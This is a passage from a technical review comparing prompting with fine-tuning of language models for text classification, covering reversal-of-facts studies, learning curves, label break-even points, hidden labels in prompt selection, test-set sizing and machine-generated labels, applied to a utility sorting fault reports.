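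Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They used made-up facts so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. In the best-known test, 3,600 training sentences describe fictional celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the name always comes before the description, for example "Daphne Barrington" before "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The researchers then give the model a description and check which of four names it rates as most likely.

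With the whole training set in the prompt, accuracy was close to 100%. After plain fine-tuning it was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come at the end of training sentences, regardless of the description. Its low accuracy therefore reflects both a failure to reverse facts and a bias towards certain names.

In a follow-up, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) dealt with that habit by also training Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce every name without a description. The fine-tuned model still failed to answer reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each.

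The gap between the two methods was smaller in some of the other tests of Lampinen and colleagues:

| Test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | From description to name | Prompting near 100%, fine-tuning near zero |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | "Femp are more dangerous than glon", so glon are less dangerous than femp | Prompting ahead, by less |
| Separate syllogisms | All glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | Prompting far ahead, fine-tuning above chance |
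| Linked facts, rephrased | A trained fact in other words | Prompting slightly ahead |
| Linked facts, reversed or combined | From "gruds are abmes" to "abmes include gruds" | Prompting ahead, fine-tuning above chance on reversals |
| Linked facts, new category | Everything that follows from a category's one known fact | Almost no gap, and both methods did poorly |

Nonsense words appear to make prompts less effective. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the full dataset in the prompt fell considerably.

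The linked facts came from a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, described in 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning could sometimes reverse these facts because other facts supported the same answer. If the articles state that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, a model can also use the wings to associate eagles with birds. Real documents often contain this kind of overlap, so the celebrity test probably exaggerates how often fine-tuning would fail on them, although an isolated entry in a valve register would have no such support.

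Model size also mattered. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests of linked facts, including syllogisms.

The data were not perfectly matched. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents into the prompt, because the model performed worse with longer prompts. Prompting therefore did better than fine-tuning despite using less text, although the documents repeated many facts.

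### Training on inferences made in context

Lampinen and colleagues then used the strength of prompting to repair fine-tuning. The method needs no human labels and has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites each training sentence on its own. The instruction includes examples of rephrasing and reversal.
2. The model receives the entire training set and one document from it, and writes out everything that follows from that document in combination with the rest.
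3. Fine-tuning then runs on the original text and these inferences together.

On the reversed celebrities, this raised fine-tuning to about the level of prompting. On the linked facts, it often did better than prompting, and it also improved answers to rephrased questions. The original documents already implied all the added statements, but the fine-tuned model could use them only once they appeared explicitly in the training data. After training, the model can answer from a short prompt, so the extra computation happens once instead of at every query.

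Splitting documents into single sentences, each a separate training example, made the method work better. If a document states a fact twice, the model can predict the second statement from the first, so it learns little from the second. Splitting avoids this. But without the added inferences, splitting sometimes made fine-tuning worse.

The method helps only with the documents it is applied to. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of invented facts and added inferences to only one. On the other set, the model did no better than after plain fine-tuning. The added sentences supply particular conclusions rather than a general ability to draw them. The utility would have to repeat the process whenever its network documents changed, and any wrong inference would become training data.

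Chaudhry and colleagues also tried training the model to reason about facts stored in its weights. After it had learned the documents, they fine-tuned it on a few worked examples of reasoning and then rewarded correct answers to 974 questions. This improved answers on both sets of facts, and on syllogisms about the first set, the model did about as well as with all the documents in the prompt. It remained far behind on questions that could only be answered by reversing a fact. For these, it had to recall one name after another and check each description, and it often made mistakes. The method also needs questions with known answers, which a team without labels may not have.

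Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using its prompt, as the theory of Lee and colleagues predicts. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on translation. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models made poorer use of a closely related example in the prompt than before. Training with randomly chosen examples in each prompt made this worse, while training with only the most similar examples lowered accuracy on inputs that had no close match. A mixture of random and similar examples largely avoided both problems. If the utility wants a fine-tuned model to benefit from corrections that engineers add to the prompt, its training data should include prompts with random examples and prompts with similar ones.

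### Learning the rules of an artificial language

Ghosh and colleagues wanted a task that had no meaning or instructions and that pretraining could not have covered, so they used artificial languages, each defined by a grammar that generates strings of symbols. For example, part of a correct string might be 6 5 8 7 3 1, and changing the last symbol to 2 would break the rules. They used the same correct strings for prompting and fine-tuning, up to 1,024 where the prompt had room, to teach models which new strings were also correct.

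A natural measure is the loss on new correct strings, which is the average negative log probability the model assigns to each symbol, so a low loss means the model gives the string a high probability. The losses of the two models have different baselines, because the fine-tuned model scores a string alone, using new weights, while the prompted model scores it after a list of examples, using the old weights. A low loss also does not prove that a model has learned the rules, because the loss on strings with small mistakes fell too as the number of examples grew.

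The discriminative test avoids this by comparing losses only within one method. For each correct string $s$ and incorrect string $s'$, it checks which has the lower loss:

$$\text{AUC}=\Pr\big[\text{loss}(s)<\text{loss}(s')\big]$$

An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that the model always gives the correct string a lower loss. In the strictest version, each incorrect string is a single edit away from a correct one. If a long prompt lowers every loss by the same amount, the AUC does not change.

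Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on enough strings, for example 512, every model reached an AUC above 0.99. Prompting results varied much more, and with up to 32 examples the average AUC for each model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. At equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning was usually ahead, and its lead grew as examples were added. Three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, did nearly as well with prompting as with fine-tuning. Very long prompts did not close the gap, because models with room for 1,536 examples stopped improving before they reached that number.

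For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers changed between one and five rules of the grammar. The two methods scored about the same, and both did well only when a single rule had changed. This is a weak test of robustness because a model that had learned the original rules perfectly should reject a string that breaks them, even if the changed grammar allows it. Nothing in the examples indicates which rules will change. HANS is closer to the utility's problem with drought reports, because its inputs are unusual but the meaning of "follows from" stays the same.

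Ghosh and colleagues also ran both methods on MNLI, where fine-tuning did better on both the kinds of text used in training and new kinds. This result agrees with Mosbach and colleagues but not with Ghosh and colleagues' own grammar results. Ghosh and colleagues attribute it to unclear boundaries between the kinds of text and the risk that some models had seen MNLI in pretraining. Another possible reason is that the task itself stayed the same. They also criticise Mosbach and colleagues for using a score that does not compare the methods fairly. That criticism seems too strong, since Mosbach and colleagues checked whether the model gave "Yes" or "No" the higher probability, which is a comparison within one method.

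The study used no instruction-tuned models and fixed one learning rate for each model family. Prompting was least accurate when the symbols were tokens that are rare in pretraining. This fits the drop that Lampinen and colleagues saw with nonsense names, and suggests that tests with invented material underestimate how well prompting works on ordinary text.

### Planning and tagging with a small model

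Bohnet and colleagues compared prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning on 13 tasks, using Gemma 3 and the same 64 or 128 examples for each method. Both forms of fine-tuning clearly beat prompting on two planning tasks: rearranging blocks into a target layout, and delivering packages by truck and aeroplane.

With 64 examples, prompting beat both training methods on four tagging tasks, such as labelling parts of speech or giving the dictionary form of each word. With 128, they had almost caught up. Part-of-speech accuracy through prompting rose from 83.5% with one example to 89.4% with 128, so the model largely had this skill already. Prompting's lead at 64 examples is uncertain, because the paper says elsewhere that prompting was less accurate than full fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging with that many examples. On general-knowledge questions and school mathematics, going from 64 to 128 examples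 made little difference with any method.

Under full fine-tuning, question answering collapsed within a few training steps at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. At 0.0001 it survived, but the model did not properly learn to tag. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that lowering the rate does not solve the problem, although they allow that some setting might. They tried only three rates, and in later experiments, lower rates avoided much of the forgetting. LoRA preserved question answering with 64 examples, but performance declined as the training set grew.

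The paper shows single training runs, without the repeated samples that Mosbach and colleagues used, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Task | Full fine-tuning settings | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues | OPT, 125 million to 30 billion | Whether one sentence follows from another | 40 epochs, rate 0.00001 | Similar | Training ahead at 6.7 and 13 billion, otherwise close |
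| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Invented facts | 200 to 1,000 steps, rate 0.0003 | Prompting slightly ahead | Prompting usually ahead |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 18 models, 0.5 to 13 billion | Artificial grammars | Up to 50 epochs, rate 0.000005 to 0.00005 | Training usually ahead | Tied |
| Bohnet and colleagues | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Tagging, planning and questions | Rate 0.0001 to 0.001 | Depends on the task | Loss of other abilities at the higher rates |

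The kind of task explains most of the disagreement. The training data may state a fact in only one direction ("A is B" but never "B is A"), and training strengthens that direction. When the fact is in the prompt, the model can apply everything it knows about language and logic to it. Prompting therefore suits facts better, especially when users will ask about them in unexpected ways.

Fine-tuning, however, has the advantage over prompting when the model has to learn form, and the advantage grows with the number of examples. Every string from an artificial grammar illustrates the same few rules, so each training example reinforces the others. The same is true of examples that follow a fixed labelling convention, such as when the utility's staff choose "other".

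For skills, the result depends on what the model can already do. Gemma could tag words without examples, so a prompt only had to show it the required format. It could not plan well, and examples in the prompt did not teach it to. In a small experiment, Lampinen and colleagues tested both methods on an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Prompting worked better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving.

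Short training is unlikely to be the main reason fine-tuning failed in the celebrity experiment. Too few epochs can make fine-tuning look worse than it is, and 1,000 steps would cover this training set only four or five times. But fine-tuning did well on the same test once the training data included reversed statements.

The learning rate matters most for side effects. Mosbach and colleagues trained at a hundredth of the highest rate that Bohnet and colleagues used, and their fine-tuned models performed well on unfamiliar sentences. The researchers did not measure whether the models lost other abilities, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

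Larger models tend to make better use of prompts. Flash did better than Flash-8B, and OPT-30B used its examples better than the smaller OPT models did. The trend is not reliable between similar models, as Mistral-7B learned grammars from its prompt better than Mistral-12B did. Comparisons that use only small models may still underestimate what prompting can do today.

### Prompting with no examples on current models

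None of the four studies tests zero-shot prompting of a current frontier model, which is what a team without labels would try first. Their few-shot results do not establish how well this would work. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 4 Scout classified texts best with no examples and got worse as the researchers added them. Llama 3.3 70B also did worse with examples than without.

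In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) compared several trained models with two recent commercial models that were given only an instruction. The models sorted Reddit posts into four groups: anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and suicidal thoughts. Each post's label was the forum where it had appeared. Because 69% of the anxiety posts contained "anxiety" or a related word, the researchers repeated the test after deleting the names of all four conditions. The table gives F1 scores for anxiety.

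| Model | Method | Original posts | Condition names deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | Trained on 29,558 posts | 0.781 | 0.632 |
| MentalBERT, 110 million parameters | Fine-tuned on 29,558 posts | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA on 9,997 posts | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Instruction only | 0.806 | 0.720 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Instruction only | 0.846 | Not tested |

On the original posts, the fine-tuned Qwen model beat one commercial model and lost to the other. With the condition names removed from the posts, it scored 16 points below GPT-5.6 Luna. Fine-tuning may have taught it to rely on those names, but the models also differ in size and pretraining, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. Testing the Qwen model without fine-tuning, using only an instruction, would have helped. The utility could face the same problem if most of its training reports about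 burst mains contained the word "burst" and customers in a new district used other words for the same fault.

The commercial models could probably have done better. Huynh and Pham used the same prompt for all the language models, and 15% of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers matched none of the four labels and counted as wrong. A clearer output format might have recovered some of these answers without any training. They tested both commercial models on 5,000 posts and the others on 9,167, although the mix of labels was almost the same.

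*When Rubrics Change* (2026) compared instructions with fine-tuning on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored essays under different rubrics. Fine-tuning raised F1 from 0.222 to 0.353, but accuracy only from 37.2% to 39.9%. The larger gain in F1 came with better use of the full range of marks. The best fine-tuned version performed about as well as GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, did with only a prompt.

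Some tasks need training data even with the strongest models. *VRLLM* (2026) tested several frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4, on 10,000 records from a company's private transaction data. The prompts explained each field but gave no solved examples. At the false-alarm rate set for production use, none of the models detected a single target case. Detecting cases at that rate requires very fine ranking, and one of the models gave scores so close together that they could hardly be used to rank the transactions. The relevant patterns were also specific to the company's data, so general knowledge helped little. Fault reports are much better suited to prompting without examples, because they are written in ordinary language and each needs only one of twelve labels.

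## Learning curves: how many labels make training worthwhile

A learning-curve study varies the number of labelled examples, which the matched comparisons held fixed. Researchers train a model on 10 labelled examples, then on 50, 100 and so on, and plot its accuracy against the number of labels. A model prompted without examples uses none of these labels, so its accuracy is a flat line. The trained model usually starts below that line and climbs. The break-even point is the number of labels at which the two lines cross, and beyond it the trained model is more accurate.

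Suppose a prompted model sorts 75% of the utility's reports correctly, and a small trained model sorts 50% correctly after training on 50 labels, 70% after 200 and 80% after 600. The trained model then overtakes the prompted one somewhere between 200 and 600 labels. At 40 reports an afternoon, the engineer would need 5 to 15 afternoons to label that many.

A different sample of 200 reports would give a somewhat different curve, so some studies add a stricter criterion. Let $\bar a$ be the average score over repeated runs and $s$ the standard deviation, with $T$ for training on $n$ labels and $P$ for prompting. The stricter break-even point is the smallest $n$ for which

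$$\bar a_T(n)-s_T(n)\;>\;\bar a_P+s_P$$

Beyond this point, an unlucky training run still beats a lucky prompting run.

### The estimate of 100 labels

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured both points with eight language models on eight English classification tasks. They fine-tuned the small text encoders BERT and RoBERTa on between 10 examples and the full training set, and repeated each run 100 times. The prompted models included GPT-4o mini and open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On average, fine-tuning needed about 100 labels to match prompting, and meeting the stricter criterion took 100 to 200% more.

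That average combines all the models and tasks. The next table compares only the best model of each kind, and no task in it has a zero-shot break-even point near 100.

| Task | Categories | Labels to beat zero-shot prompting | Stricter criterion | Labels to beat few-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type (TREC) | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 |
| User's intent | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| News topic | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 |
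| Encyclopedia topic | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Sentiment | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Same meaning or not | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 |
| Grammatical or not | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 |

The binary tasks needed at least roughly ten times as many labels as the tasks with more categories. The number of categories may not explain this difference, because three of the four binary tasks test grammar, paraphrase or reading comprehension, while the others mostly involve identifying a text's topic.

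These figures are out of date, because the general models were released in 2024 or earlier. Pecher and colleagues also gave all of them a prompt that they had developed on one model, Mistral-7B. A better prompt or a stronger model would raise the general model's score, so a fine-tuned model would need more labels to match it.

### Measurements with models from 2026

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe released Jev, a "typed decision model" that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, with no training on the task. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, compared Jev with two kinds of trained model on the same test items, the text encoder DeBERTa-v3-large and the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5-4B. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by compressing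 the frozen weights. They counted a trained model as ahead of Jev only when the whole 95% interval for the difference lay above zero.

| Dataset | Categories | Jev's F1 without labels | Labels DeBERTa needed | Labels Qwen with QLoRA needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 0.514 | 100 to 250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 0.752 | 250 to 500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question type (TREC) | 6 | 0.922 | 1,000 to 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 |
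| Requests to a home assistant | 64 | 0.908 | 2,500 to 5,000 | 500 to 2,500 |
| Requests to a general assistant | 150 | 0.978 | Not reached with 14,939 | 500 to 2,500, by a narrow margin |

Both studies include TREC. In 2024, a small encoder needed about 30 labels to outperform the best prompted model. DeBERTa's average score matched Jev's at about 765 labels, and its lead became clear only between 1,000 and 2,500. The studies used different encoders and prompts, so the size of the increase is approximate, but one would expect better general models to raise the number of labels needed.

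The order of the tasks has also reversed, and here those with few categories needed the fewest labels. Iqbal and colleagues suggest two reasons: a fixed number of labels gives fewer examples per category when there are many categories, and Jev was already so accurate on the assistant requests that there were few errors left to correct through training. The second reason would also explain much of the earlier pattern, because prompted models were already good at ordinary sentiment. The utility should therefore measure the prompted model's accuracy before planning any labelling. If it is already 95% accurate, thousands of labels may add little, but if it is only 60% accurate, a few hundred could be enough.

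The results for assistant requests cover only the choice among 18 to 22 options, which always included the correct one. An earlier step would have had to pick the right group of options.

The number of labels that makes training worthwhile depends as much on the model as on the task. With 100 labels for the 150 request categories, 50 categories had no example. DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev, while Qwen with QLoRA scored only 2.6 points below because it could already use the category names and descriptions. Pecher and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that language models fine-tuned on 10 examples came close to their scores with the full training set. A team with a few hundred labels should therefore start from a language model that can already attempt the task.

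### Using the labels to improve the prompt

The prompted model's curve is flat only if the team uses its labels just for training. If the team also uses them to improve the prompt, that curve rises too.

Before testing this, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced the classifiers and other predictors from 24 published papers with Jev. Without labels, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had trained on the task's own labels. Where Jev fell short, the most common reason was a labelling convention that the category's name did not reveal. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators labelled posts that promoted hate groups as "Incitement to Violence". They used that label for 150 test posts, while Jev followed the name's literal meaning and used it for 85.

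The researchers then used 500 training labels, plus a validation set, in three ways on 13 of these tasks. They scored each way by the median share of the gap between zero-shot Jev and the published method that it closed across the tasks.

- Fine-tuning a small encoder closed 59%.
- Searching for better questions to ask Jev closed 72%. A language model proposed the questions, and a small statistical model learned to combine Jev's answers. Jev's own weights stayed the same, and a typical search cost $1.66.
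- Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA closed 97%, although the published methods had used their full training sets.

Šuppa and Kopčan had developed the search on eight of the tasks, including their test data, which could have inflated its results. On the other five tasks, which they added afterwards, it again closed 72% of the gap. The encoder and the search were about equally accurate overall, so 500 labels may not justify training a small model. LoRA scored 3.7 points higher than the search on average. The utility could also write its convention for "other" into the prompt, but this would probably recover only part of the gap. Adding such sentences to Jev's basic question gained 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 for the complete set of improved questions.

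### Tasks where trained models kept a lead

Legal classification relies heavily on conventions. *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) built 260 tasks from two databases of US court decisions, such as identifying whether a ruling overturned a precedent. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model reached 87% accuracy, compared with 78% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the prompted models. Even a fine-tuned 135-million-parameter model reached 77%.

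The researchers drew learning curves for ten of these tasks, training a separate model on 10 to 1,000 examples of each. Within that range, the trained model matched or beat Claude on seven. To save money, they scored Claude on only 100 examples per task, so its scores are uncertain by roughly 8 points either way, and the number of training examples needed to match it is uncertain too. They also did not tune the prompts, and the comparison has not been repeated here with a 2026 model. The result supports training for this kind of task, but 9 points is no longer a reliable estimate of the gain.

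*Lawma* also shows how much a team might gain by borrowing labels from a related task. When a model was trained only on appeals-court cases, its accuracy gain on Supreme Court cases peaked at 18.8 points a fifth of the way through training, then fell to 11.3 points. Its final accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 82.4% for the model that had also trained on Supreme Court cases. If the utility trained on the electricity company's reports, it would need some labelled reports of its own to know when to stop.

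In *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?*, Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model to turn written requests into automated workflows at the software company ServiceNow. They trained it on 2,278 workflows and about 7,000 examples of filling in workflow steps, and scored each output from 0 to 100 by its similarity to a reference workflow. The fine-tuned model beat the best prompted models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 12.4 points on workflows from ten customers and by 7.2 points on requests from expert users.

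The fine-tuned model's lead depended on what the request contained. It did better on details specific to the company's software and on steps that a request implied but did not state, which the labelling guidelines had covered. The prompted models did better on loops, at about 72 against 64. Loops are part of general programming, which these models had learned in pretraining. These comparisons rest on small groups of requests, and only 22 requests involved loops.

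*Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) reported that, across 32 datasets in eight languages, fine-tuning on a few examples beat zero-shot prompting on every task except sentiment. In the Jev comparison, however, fine-tuning beat prompting on financial sentiment, possibly because annotators had labelled that dataset from an investor's point of view, which is another example of a labelling convention.

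Adding training examples also stops improving a model at some point. In *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025), a language model learned from professionally written examples how to identify customers' needs. Its performance rose steadily between 75 and 600 examples and then levelled off, although 1,549 were available. The 600 examples worked equally well whether they came from four product categories or ten.

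### With only 10 to 50 examples

With very few labels, a language model's general knowledge can help more than training. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, used tables of patient data to predict deaths from sepsis, the spread of gastric cancer and the type of acute leukaemia. They put 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes into the prompts of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained conventional methods such as logistic regression on the same patients. All three datasets appeared after the language models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

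With fewer than 50 patients, the language models did better on average than the conventional methods. With 10 patients, they ranked new patients by risk about as well as the conventional methods did with 50. Their performance also depended much less on which patients were in the sample.

The researchers then removed the medical context by replacing names such as "creatinine" with codes such as "C1", rescaling the numbers and renaming the outcomes 0 and 1. The language models' advantage disappeared, so it had come from prior knowledge of the measurements, not from a better way of finding patterns in ten cases. The utility's categories have meaningful names, which gives prompting the same kind of advantage.

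Other clinical studies disagree about which approach is better in general. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) favours locally trained models, while *ClinicRealm*, which included reasoning models, challenges the view that language models usually do worse. Neither study establishes which approach is better with ten patients, where a locally trained model has very little to learn from.

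### Labels hidden in the choice of prompt

A break-even point can be inaccurate if some of the labels used are not counted. Perez and colleagues warned about such uncounted labels, and the image model CLIP is an extreme example. Its developers described its accuracy on the ImageNet dataset as zero-shot, but they had tuned the prompts and category names on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. They reported that tuning the prompts alone had raised accuracy by 5%.

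Trained models have the same problem. ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a language model on 32 examples, averaged about 77 on a set of eight language tasks when its developers used extra labels to choose the settings. When Perez and colleagues chose two of those settings using only the 32 examples, the average fell to about 73, below two older methods that ADAPET had seemed to beat. The researchers also found that they chose prompts no more reliably with 40 examples than with 5.

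Labels that were used but not counted can move the break-even point in either direction. If they were used for the prompt, the flat line showing the prompted model's score is too high, and training appears to need more labels than it does. If they were used to choose the training settings, training appears to need fewer. Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that influenced any decision. By that rule, Šuppa and Kopčan used between 876 and 1,500 labels rather than 500.

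For their main curves, Iqbal and colleagues chose settings using a separate labelled set, which had 775 examples for financial sentiment. To check how much this mattered, they did a second run in which the examples for choosing settings came out of the training budget. DeBERTa's score on financial sentiment with 100 labels fell from 64.3 to 51.0, partly because it now trained on only 80. Its break-even ranges stayed the same because they lay at larger budgets. Qwen with QLoRA lost its narrow lead over Jev on the 150 request categories.

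The utility could overestimate a prompt's accuracy in the same way. Suppose an engineer tries ten prompts on 100 sorted reports and keeps the best. If all ten have a true accuracy of 80% and make unrelated errors, the winner will score about 86% on average, by luck. Prompts for the same model tend to share errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. The engineer should choose the prompt on one set of reports and measure its accuracy on another.

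### What a small test set can show

If a system sorts 80 of 100 randomly chosen reports correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}\approx0.08$$

The true accuracy is therefore probably between 72% and 88%. This range is narrow enough to reject the system if the utility needs 95% accuracy, but too wide to choose between two similar systems. The sample is also too small to estimate accuracy well on rare categories, since a category that makes up 3% of reports would appear about three times.

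Suppose the prompted model is really 80% accurate and the trained one 85%. If the utility tests each on its own random sample, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reports per system is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times0.20+0.85\times0.15)}{0.05^2}\approx900$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. The engineer would have to sort about 1,800 reports in all.

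Testing both systems on the same reports takes far fewer labels than testing them on separate samples. Each label is used for both systems, which halves the number needed. Sharing reports usually reduces it further, because some reports are easy for both systems and others are impossible for both, such as those where the customer left out the relevant fact. These reports cannot show which system is better, but with separate samples, one system may happen to get more of the hard ones, which adds noise to the comparison. Sharing the reports removes this noise.

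Let $D$ be the share of reports that exactly one system gets right, and $d$ the difference in accuracy. The number of shared reports is then approximately

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(D-d^2)}{d^2}$$

| Reports that exactly one system gets right | Reports needed to detect 85% against 80% |
|---|---|
| 29% (unrelated errors) | About 900 |
| 15% | About 460 |
| 9% | About 275 |

In the last row, only the trained model is right on 7% of reports, and only the prompted model is right on 2%. The utility can estimate $D$ without labels by running both systems on the unsorted reports and counting how often they disagree. This count is an upper limit on $D$, because the systems sometimes disagree when both are wrong.

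Several of the tasks above reached break-even with fewer training labels than even the smallest of these test sets contains. With 300 labels in total, the utility might be able to train a model that beats its prompt by 5 points, but it would have too few labelled reports left to confirm the gain.

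## Training without human labels: unlabelled text and labels made by the model

A team without human labels can still train a model on unlabelled text, or on labels that a model produces. Some of these methods give the model new information, while others only help it use information it already had. None can teach it how the utility's staff use "other", because that convention appears nowhere in the reports.

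Using test labels to choose settings or decide when to stop training can also inflate the results of these methods.

### Continued pretraining before fine-tuning

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested a recipe that many teams still follow. They started from RoBERTa and trained it in up to three steps:

1. Domain-adaptive pretraining runs the original pretraining objective on 2 to 8 billion tokens from one domain, such as biomedical papers.
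2. Task-adaptive pretraining does the same for 100 epochs on the task's own training texts, without their labels.
3. Supervised fine-tuning then uses the labels.

The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for five of the eight tasks and the average of all eight.

| Task | Labels in step 3 | Fine-tuning only | After domain text | After task text | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a citation | 1,688 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
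| Chemicals and proteins | 4,169 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Partisan news | 515 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Helpful reviews | 115,251 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| News topic | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Average of 8 | | 81.3 | 84.0 | 83.2 | 84.8 |

The average gain of 3.5 points depends heavily on the citation task, which had only 139 test examples. Over the other seven tasks, the average gain was 2.2 points. Training on text from an unrelated domain usually lowered scores. For example, RoBERTa's score on partisan news fell from 86.6 to 76.4 after it trained on computer science papers. The gains therefore came from the content of the text, not just from more training.

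The utility's reports would serve as task text, and training on them takes little compute. However, every score in the table also depended on hundreds or thousands of labels, so the method makes labels more useful but does not remove the need for them.

Newer results show a similar pattern. *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) trained a language model to turn users' questions into better search queries. On one dataset, accuracy was 42.8% without training, 48.9% after continued pretraining, 52.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 62.2% after both. On two other datasets, both stages together added only 3.7 and 5.5 points.

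Continued pretraining can weaken a chat model's ability to follow instructions. To preserve this ability, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) merged the weights of a model trained on clinical text with those of the original chat model.

### Training on documents or retrieving them

Continued pretraining can also teach a model facts, which makes it an alternative to retrieval. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compared the two on questions about a small collection of documents. It used a method called EntiGraph to generate a large amount of new text from the documents, then trained Llama 3 8B on that text. The model's accuracy without access to the documents rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. This was more than 80% of the gain that the original model got from retrieval, which almost always found the right passage. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

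The generated text was probably essential. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) reports that training on raw documents often produces shallow memorisation, leaving the model unable to recall the facts or reason with them. Lampinen and colleagues fixed a similar weakness by adding inferences to the training data. Background material can also help. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that text on loosely related topics mainly improved recall of facts from new documents, while text on prerequisite topics helped more with inferences. If the utility trained a model on its pump manuals, it could add a hydraulics textbook to the training data.

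Retrieval also has a weakness, because a model may not search when it is wrongly confident of the answer. Retrieval is still the better starting point for the utility's network documents, because a model trained on them would need retraining every time they changed.

Many teams have written rules but no examples of their use. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, trained models on such rules directly. In one version, a model trains first on a set of instructions with examples of following them, then on the text of a new instruction alone. With Qwen3-14B, training on one new instruction written as code worked about as well as training on 100 examples. But the trained models followed instructions less reliably than models given the same instructions in the prompt. The utility's twelve category definitions fit easily into a prompt, so training on them would gain little.

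### Labels from a general model

A team can also have a general model label its data, then train a smaller model on the data with these labels, called pseudo-labels. The smaller model costs less to run and can stay on the utility's own computers.

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) gave two Qwen2.5 models three solved examples of each task and had them label up to 5,000 texts. Lu and Smith then trained RoBERTa on these labels, five times per task. The table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy in percent.

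| Task | Human labels | Labels from the 3-billion model | Labels from the 7-billion model | 7-billion labels, partly replaced by human ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Product categories | 96.3 | 66.1 | 92.7 | 95.1 |
| Political stance | 83.6 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 81.6 |
| Hate speech and offensive language | 91.1 | 86.9 | 83.9 | 89.2 |

Machine labels were nearly as good as human labels for film reviews, but much worse for political stance. Models trained on machine labels were also less stable. For political stance, 82% of predictions were the same in all five runs with human labels, compared with 30% with labels from the larger Qwen model.

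Lu and Smith explain the loss by splitting the expected error approximately into two parts:

$$\text{error}\approx \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_S)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_S\,\|\,\hat P)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the true probability of each label for a text, $P_S$ is the labeller's probability and $\hat P$ is the small model's. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. More machine-labelled text brings the small model closer to the labeller, but the labeller's own error stays the same, so accuracy levels off early.

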